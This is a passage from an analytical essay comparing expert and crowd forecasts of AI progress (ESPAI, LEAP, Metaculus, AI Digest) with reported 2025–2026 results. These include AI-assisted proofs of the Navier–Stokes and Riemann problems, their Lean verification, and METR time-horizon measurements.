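None of the nine tasks looks late compared with the 2023 forecasts. But all nine come from areas where Levermore had already found faster progress than expected, so they can't show that researchers were too cautious about AI in general. Only six of the 39 tasks had median dates more than ten years away, among them mathematical research, writing and replicating research papers, and wiring a house.

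Nobody seems to have published a full scoring of the 2023 list. The 2016 survey is also due to be scored again, because researchers gave 28 of its 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and that period ended in mid-2026.

### Every task or every job

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both, and later for 11. The average change was 1.0 year earlier. However, Grace and colleagues compared the more recent forecasts with those from 2016 and found that the dates had moved later for 15 of 18 tasks.

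The forecasts for human-level AI changed much more between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI will be feasible, and others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labour.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
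| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the median forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were 69 years apart. Yet an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Under both definitions, respondents were also supposed to consider only whether automation is feasible, not whether it would be adopted, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

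Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or they may have ignored the instruction about adoption. Before the question about all occupations, they also had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult job first may have made full automation seem further away.

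The forecasts for single occupations suggest that wording affected the answers. Researchers expected the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI would include everything that people in those jobs do. Respondents who considered one familiar job in detail were more cautious than those who considered all human work at once.

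The averaging method probably widens the gap, because a large minority who expect some jobs to last for centuries can delay the combined median by decades. Adamczewski instead pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and reported the median expert's forecast. *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* quotes the result, which is a 20% chance of automating everything by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI forecast is 50% by 2047, so the same survey can support probabilities of 20% and 50% for almost the same date.

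AI Impacts used a third method, asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If it had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, a constant pace would imply 20 years for the whole distance. The median projection was 19 years to human-level performance, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour. These projections don't account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Human-level performance in one area is a much lower bar than HLMI, so the projections don't confirm the HLMI date, but they make 93 years look less plausible.

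These disagreements make any single date from ESPAI weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. If it arrived in 2040, that would be seven years before the date from one question and 76 years before the date from the other. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. The larger group of respondents in 2023 does not explain the 13-year shift, since people from the two original conferences gave nearly the same HLMI date as the other respondents. Researchers seem to have changed their minds after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, when the evidence was already public.

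AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and, in its *FAQ* of October 2025, promised to release the results soon. The *FAQ* describes the forecasts as "rough estimates".

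## Research mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

Researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey expected two mathematical tasks to take AI the longest of the 39 listed. Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 22 years, until about 2045, for proving theorems that today's top journals would publish, and 27 years, until about 2050, for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when an OpenAI system solved a second in September 2026. That was about 24 years earlier than the median forecast for such a problem, the largest gap in years between a forecast and an AI milestone of this period.

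A median doesn't show how unlikely the researchers thought a solution by 2026 was. If they had considered every year equally promising, a median of 27 years would have given the first three years a chance of

*1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%*

A probability of 7% corresponds to about 3.8 bits of surprise, close to the 3.6 bits for Christiano's forecast of the olympiad gold medal. Most respondents probably thought success less likely in the first few years than later, so the true figure may be lower.

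### The LEAP panel and its Millennium question

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started its LEAP survey in June 2025 and plans to send the panel new questions every month through 2028. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. None of the expert groups consists of mathematicians. FRI asks for reasons as well as probabilities, and the reasons given in the first three rounds came to 1.7 million words. The four expert groups rarely disagreed. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20.

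In the second round, FRI asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert answered 20.4% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, when a quarter of them put the probability at 81% or above and a quarter put it at 30% or below. If the probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, the experts' medians imply a 50% chance by about 2037. That is 13 years earlier than ESPAI's date, but LEAP's question is easier because substantial help from AI counts.

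FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a co-author of LEAP's research, about how he answered this question. Mayland began with the wording, under which an AI has "substantially assisted" if five mathematicians in the field would agree that its part of the solution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without the AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland put the chance of a solution meeting that deadline at 2%.

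For the later deadlines, Mayland considered how slowly people had solved the seven Millennium problems. They were roughly 100 years old on average, and only one had been solved. He did not know whether scores on mathematics benchmarks were relevant. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland then imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and looked for the most likely cause. He decided that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it, and settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

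Hassabis's remark pointed to mid-2026, which was only a few months off and far more accurate than the surveys, although a rival company reached the milestone first. Other forecasters still had reason to discount the remark, because Hassabis stated no probability, had a commercial interest in optimism and presumably knew about unpublished work. Mayland gave it some weight, and his 2030 forecast was almost twice the panel's median.

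Because of the Clay rules, LEAP's scores may not reflect what happened. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will almost certainly earn a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though an AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. OpenAI's solution can count for 2030 if a journal publishes it by the end of 2028 and the Clay Institute then acts promptly. With the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the Institute's announcement, and a similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve as "no". A panelist who knew the rules could therefore have answered 20% while expecting AI to solve a problem well before 2030. Mayland thought this might explain why so many others gave lower probabilities than he did.

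### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved, by people or AI. In July 2026 the community forecast was still in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the days before the announcement, it was 2035, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). About a month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050.

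The lowest estimate came from Claude, the AI model that helped to find the proof. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median of 2035 exceeds that limit, since it implies about 0.8% for 40 days if each day is equally likely to bring a proof. Claude's biggest mistake was to overlook the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

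### What the problems ask

The Navier–Stokes prize question is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed grows without limit. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four versions. In two, smooth flows stay smooth. In the other two, a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it, and OpenAI's system proved both of these. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the fluid in the system's solution starts at rest. The force creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

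The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. Nobody has a simple rule for finding the next prime, but a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the exact statement: every non-trivial zero of this function lies on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. If so, the error in the estimate for primes is always small. For *x* above about 2,700, it is less than

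*√x × ln x ÷ 8π*

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The formula limits the error in the estimate to 1.1 million, or 0.003%. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis. All of these now hold without that assumption.

### The results of 2026

AI had begun to settle well-known research problems a few months before the Navier–Stokes solution. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra. In August he and Claude answered an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. A geometer quoted in Quanta Magazine complained that the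 nearly 100-page paper was very badly written.

On 3 September, Tao (2026) called it "increasingly realistic" that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would appear. OpenAI's agents reached a solution two days later. The company had set them to work on all six open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 working at once, and that the Navier–Stokes work cost millions of dollars in computing.

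On 6 October OpenAI published a collection of solutions to open problems. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 377 results, perhaps because some results came with more than one manuscript. The most important result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but not necessarily all on one line. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker version.

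On 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis, written as about 17 million lines of computer code. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down without any outside force. As Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the pair used a computer to build an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one exists near it.

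### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge wrote the proof with Claude in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, every definition, statement and step is written in code. Lean breaks each step down into a few basic rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that every rule has been followed and rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. An author can skip a step by typing "sorry", but Lean then lists the gap among the finished theorem's assumptions.

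The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If an author defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean might correctly verify a theorem about something else. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

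A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour. The formal statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. Several checking programs written in different languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

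According to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude wrote the kernel of one of those two programs. That would be a serious weakness if no others had been used, but *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no step contains a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A second, independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

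Mathematicians therefore know the proof is correct but don't yet understand it. Alpöge did not release a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements without proving them. As 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) points out, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved after the Lean check because its rules require publication and a two-year wait.

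OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which Torres summarises, shows that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean proof still verifies the theorem, but readers cannot rely on it to check the written one.

### AI alone and AI with an expert

Of the two, the Navier–Stokes solution is closer to being the work of AI alone. People at OpenAI chose the problems and started the agents, which then worked for 88 hours. According to Torres, most of the October results came from a single prompt. But human mathematicians had developed the general approach to Navier–Stokes over several years, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI said that its agents saw none of the pair's work before it was published, but the company could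 not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

Alpöge's contribution to the Riemann proof was much greater. Mowshowitz quotes a statement in which Alpöge wrote that he thought of combining two very different lines of argument that had worked on a simpler problem, and guided Claude to the right setting for them. Alpöge wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

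One step shows how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Mathematicians had already proved a related hypothesis in which a kind of polynomial replaces the whole numbers. An argument for that case uses multiplicity, meaning that a function reaches zero several times over at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers. The two looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and considered applying several in a row. Claude proposed setting the number of lifts to the square root of the limit up to which primes are counted, so counting primes up to a million would take 1,000 lifts.

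AI had already failed to prove the hypothesis with less guidance. In August, Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude could not prove it but found a related new result by accident. In September, OpenAI's agents tried it along with the other open Millennium problems and solved only Navier–Stokes. Alpöge's guidance therefore probably made an important difference. He also had a starting point that neither earlier attempt had, since the timeline in his statement begins with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

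Forecast questions differ in how much human help they allow.

| Question | Navier–Stokes, mostly AI alone | Riemann, AI guided by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: solve a long-standing problem | yes | debatable |
| LEAP: solve a Millennium problem or substantially help | yes, if the Clay Institute recognises it in time | yes, on the same condition |
| Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis resolved | does not apply | yes |

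The ESPAI question about publishable theorems is harder to settle. Many of the October results would probably interest top journals, and some came from a single prompt. But under the survey's full wording, the AI must prove such theorems routinely and autonomously, and must also come up with the theorems to prove. OpenAI's system answered questions that people had already posed. Ajeya Cotra, who writes for Planned Obsolescence, had similar trouble judging a one-year prediction about journal papers.

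### Why the forecasts stayed late

The Metaculus forecast was partly out of date because many users enter a date once and never update it. If 60 of 100 forecasters chose 2045 a year ago and the other 40 have just moved to 2028, the median is still 2045. Mowshowitz thinks up-to-date forecasts would have given a date somewhat before 2035, but not close to 2026. Outdated entries also cannot explain Tao's forecast of 2050, which was only weeks old.

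Forecasters who looked to history found a very slow record. One Millennium problem solved in 25 years suggests that the chance of another within five years is

*1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 18%*

That is close to the LEAP panel's 20.4% for 2030. Mayland thought even this rate was too high, because the problems were much older than the prize. If only one of seven problems has been solved in about 100 years, the chance of solving at least one of the other six in five years is only 4%.

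Both calculations measure how fast *people* solve these problems, and few people were trying. In *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that nothing was happening on the Riemann hypothesis and that he didn't expect anything to. Scores on the MATH benchmark were low in 2021 partly because few people were working on it. A record of little progress is weak evidence about what will happen once a company can put thousands of agents on a problem.

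Mathematicians also expected the most famous problems to need new theory. If so, an AI that had mastered the existing literature would still lack the essential idea. The quasi-Riemann proof is evidence against this. Quanta Magazine reports that it introduced no new concepts and relied instead on hidden connections between old ones, and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The evidence from the full proof is less clear. It draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which gives an advantage to a system that has read all of it, but Alpöge described one of the ideas behind it as new.

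The news gave forecasters mixed signals. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, which was a fair summary of Claude's failed attempt. The October results were a much stronger sign of progress, but forecasters had only six weeks to absorb them. The proof was also secret for the last four days before the announcement, so the public forecast from just before the announcement looks a little worse than it should.

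### P versus NP

P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was among the problems that OpenAI's agents failed to solve in September, and it was still open in early December 2026.

The Riemann proof made traders much more confident that P versus NP would be resolved soon. Within about a week, the price on a real-money prediction market for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The odds went from 19 to 1 against to roughly even. If the proof was the only reason for the rise, traders treated it as roughly 19 times more likely to occur in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 than in one where it is not.

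Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low. The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026. He considers that too high, but he thinks the market's prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. The traders had stopped assuming that famous problems take decades, but they may have shifted too much probability to the next few months.

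## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In November 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, began asking people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The large errors in the first forecasts for MATH and MMLU were already public, so the survey shows how well people forecast one year ahead when they could learn from those errors.

### The survey for 2025

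The 421 respondents to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) were mostly junior, according to Epoch AI. About three-quarters reported some experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the forecast in the 2023 ESPAI survey was 2047. Part of that gap comes from the wording, because *AI 2025 Forecasts* asked only about cognitive tasks, while ESPAI's definition covers every task.

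| Benchmark | What it tests | Score shown at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems from real Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | simple computer-use tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
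| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

RE-Bench scores are not percentages. A score of 0 matches the code that a model starts from, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

The respondents' forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They were much more accurate overall than Hypermind's in 2021.

However, the 40% median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect partly by luck, because it combined answers from before and after OpenAI announced o3. The announcement came while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after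 it.

Some of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the gap between the forecast and the result.

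### Why some forecasts missed

On Cybench, many respondents said the tasks looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting score of 35%, because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72% and missed by half as much.

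The arguments for expecting high SWE-bench scores were mostly sound. Companies were competing on this benchmark, its problems suited the new reasoning models, and scores on other tests had usually risen quickly once they passed 50%. Epoch AI was puzzled that the result was only 80.9%, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems in its own runs.

On OSWorld, the cautious respondents expected models to struggle with reading a screen, but models can do many of the tasks with typed commands instead.

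The respondents made a bigger mistake about money. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. Here too the survey's starting figure was out of date. It gave $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, when the true total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the respondents' growth rate to the correct figure gives

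*6.4 × (16 ÷ 4.7) ≈ $22 billion*

which is still more than $8 billion short. Most of the error therefore came from expecting revenue to grow two- or threefold, as it had before, when it grew almost fivefold.

Public concern, by contrast, was lower than forecast. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls, but only about 0.6% did. Some respondents had predicted a surge of worry about jobs. People who follow AI closely may easily overestimate how much others think about it.

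The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier score is

*(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26*

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons forecast did most of the damage. Respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. Biosecurity experts had made the same kind of mistake about the virology test. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, though, so the organisers had to use some judgement in deciding this result.

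### Ranges and timelines

About 110 to 150 people per question also gave an 80% range. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasts. Coverage varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench, but was only 58% for revenue. On benchmarks, these respondents avoided the narrow ranges of 2021, although people who enter a range may be more careful than the rest.

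Those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.39). The scores are therefore not evidence for either group's date over the other's, although the AI Futures Project remarks that good benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030.

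### How METR measures time horizons

The measure that forecasters of 2026 have watched most closely is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

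OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve through those two points is

*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 137)^0.81)*

where *t* is the length of the task in minutes. It gives GPT-5 about a 27% chance on an eight-hour task. The curve describes an average over very different tasks. Of those that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

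METR (2026) found that the time horizon of AI models doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, in the long-run trend from 2019 to 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March 2026 METR reported that other reasonable choices of curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

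Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a forecaster who extrapolates from progress over the first range may overestimate progress over the second.

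### Forecasts of time horizons

Some people did expect too much progress in 2025. Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the AI Futures Project, included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A reader of tdo's post noted that this curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's highest figure for the 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. Another reader pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

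Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made her predictions for 2026 in mid-January. The highest 50% horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, from Claude Opus 4.5, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. The two doubling times show how cautious that was:

*4.8 × 2^(365 ÷ 196) ≈ 17 hours*

*4.8 × 2^(365 ÷ 135) ≈ 31 hours*

Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised her forecast because recent growth might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

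Within weeks she thought she had been much too conservative. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

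Cotra's January forecast has held up better than her revision. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is slightly above her January median of 24 hours, and another six weeks of growth at that rate would bring it to about 35, still inside her original range. The comparison is inexact because the tasks differ from METR's old ones, which METR had warned could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Still, Cotra seems to have overcorrected after one surprising model, like many AI Digest respondents after o3.

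The LEAP panel forecast the 80% horizon instead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the predicted increase had occurred in under three weeks.

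The experts' forecast implies a doubling every 216 days, slightly slower than even the long-run trend. If they had assumed the 2025 rate of a doubling every 135 days, they would have forecast about 5.6 hours. They were also unlucky that a big jump came just after most of them had probably answered.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, while the panel's forecast is for 80% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the newest models, their 80% horizon is about five hours, and the panel's forecast was already too low by November.

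Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a far higher number for September, 26.7 hours at 80% success, to argue that such measures greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam's comparison implies an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes on real research tasks inside OpenAI. But the 26.7 hours is probably several times too high, because it is an estimate from an index of other benchmarks, and METR's later figure was about the same for only 50% success. Using five hours instead reduces the gap from a factor of 133 to about 25, which is still very large.

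METR's own tests of less clear-cut work support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster who predicts time horizons correctly can therefore still be wrong about how much work AI will take over.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

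In January Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status on 13 August | Task with a 20% chance | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
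| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | close | Make a festival-quality short film | not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | arguably done |

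Cotra's probabilities imply that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 80% + 5 × 20%). Three or four were done when about 60% of the forecast period had passed, so the count alone is close to what she expected. She thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead and games a little ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on track.

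The faster fields produce results that a computer can check, such as proofs and game scores. Organising a wedding, however, means dealing with caterers and guests for months, and Cotra thought that agents still lacked the reliability and judgement for it. She acknowledged that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

In the 2025 survey, she had erred in the opposite direction on benchmarks. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on almost all of them except FrontierMath, but forecast only $17 billion of revenue. For December 2026, she predicted annualised revenue of $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion.

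AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, closing it on 25 January. They have apparently not published interim results.

### One year ahead and three years ahead

Dividing the gain in a score by the gain that forecasters expected makes it possible to compare errors on different tests. For Hypermind's first MATH forecast, the ratio is

*(50.3 − 6.9) ÷ (12.7 − 6.9) ≈ 7.5*

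A ratio of 1 means that the forecast was exactly right, and a higher one means that progress was faster than expected.

| Forecast | Time ahead | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind, August 2021 | 10 months | 7.5 |
| MATH, Hypermind, August 2021 | almost 4 years | at least 1.9 |
| MATH, Metaculus, July 2022 | 1 year | 0.8 |
| MATH, Metaculus, July 2022 | 3 years | at least 1.2 |
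| Five benchmarks, AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 1 year | 0.8 to 1.7 |

The shortest forecast had the worst ratio, so a short range alone does not ensure accuracy. Within each group, though, the errors in percentage points were larger over the longer range, and both long forecasts were too low. The 100% ceiling limits these long-range errors, but forecasts of dates, such as the ESPAI researchers' date for a Millennium problem, have no similar limit.

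Who made the forecast mattered less than one might expect. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI early did as well as those who expected it late, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted almost the same time horizon. The AI Digest respondents are harder to compare with the LEAP panel because the two groups answered different questions. LEAP's experts had seen the surprises of 2025, but their forecasts for the hardest programming problems were still too low.

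The AI Digest survey allows a cleaner comparison between questions, since the same people answered all of them at the same time and for the same date. They did well on benchmarks with a published score and a visible trend, and badly on revenue and weapons risk. Their forecasts were also sensitive to recent news. One announcement moved the median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points, although the question and the deadline stayed the same.

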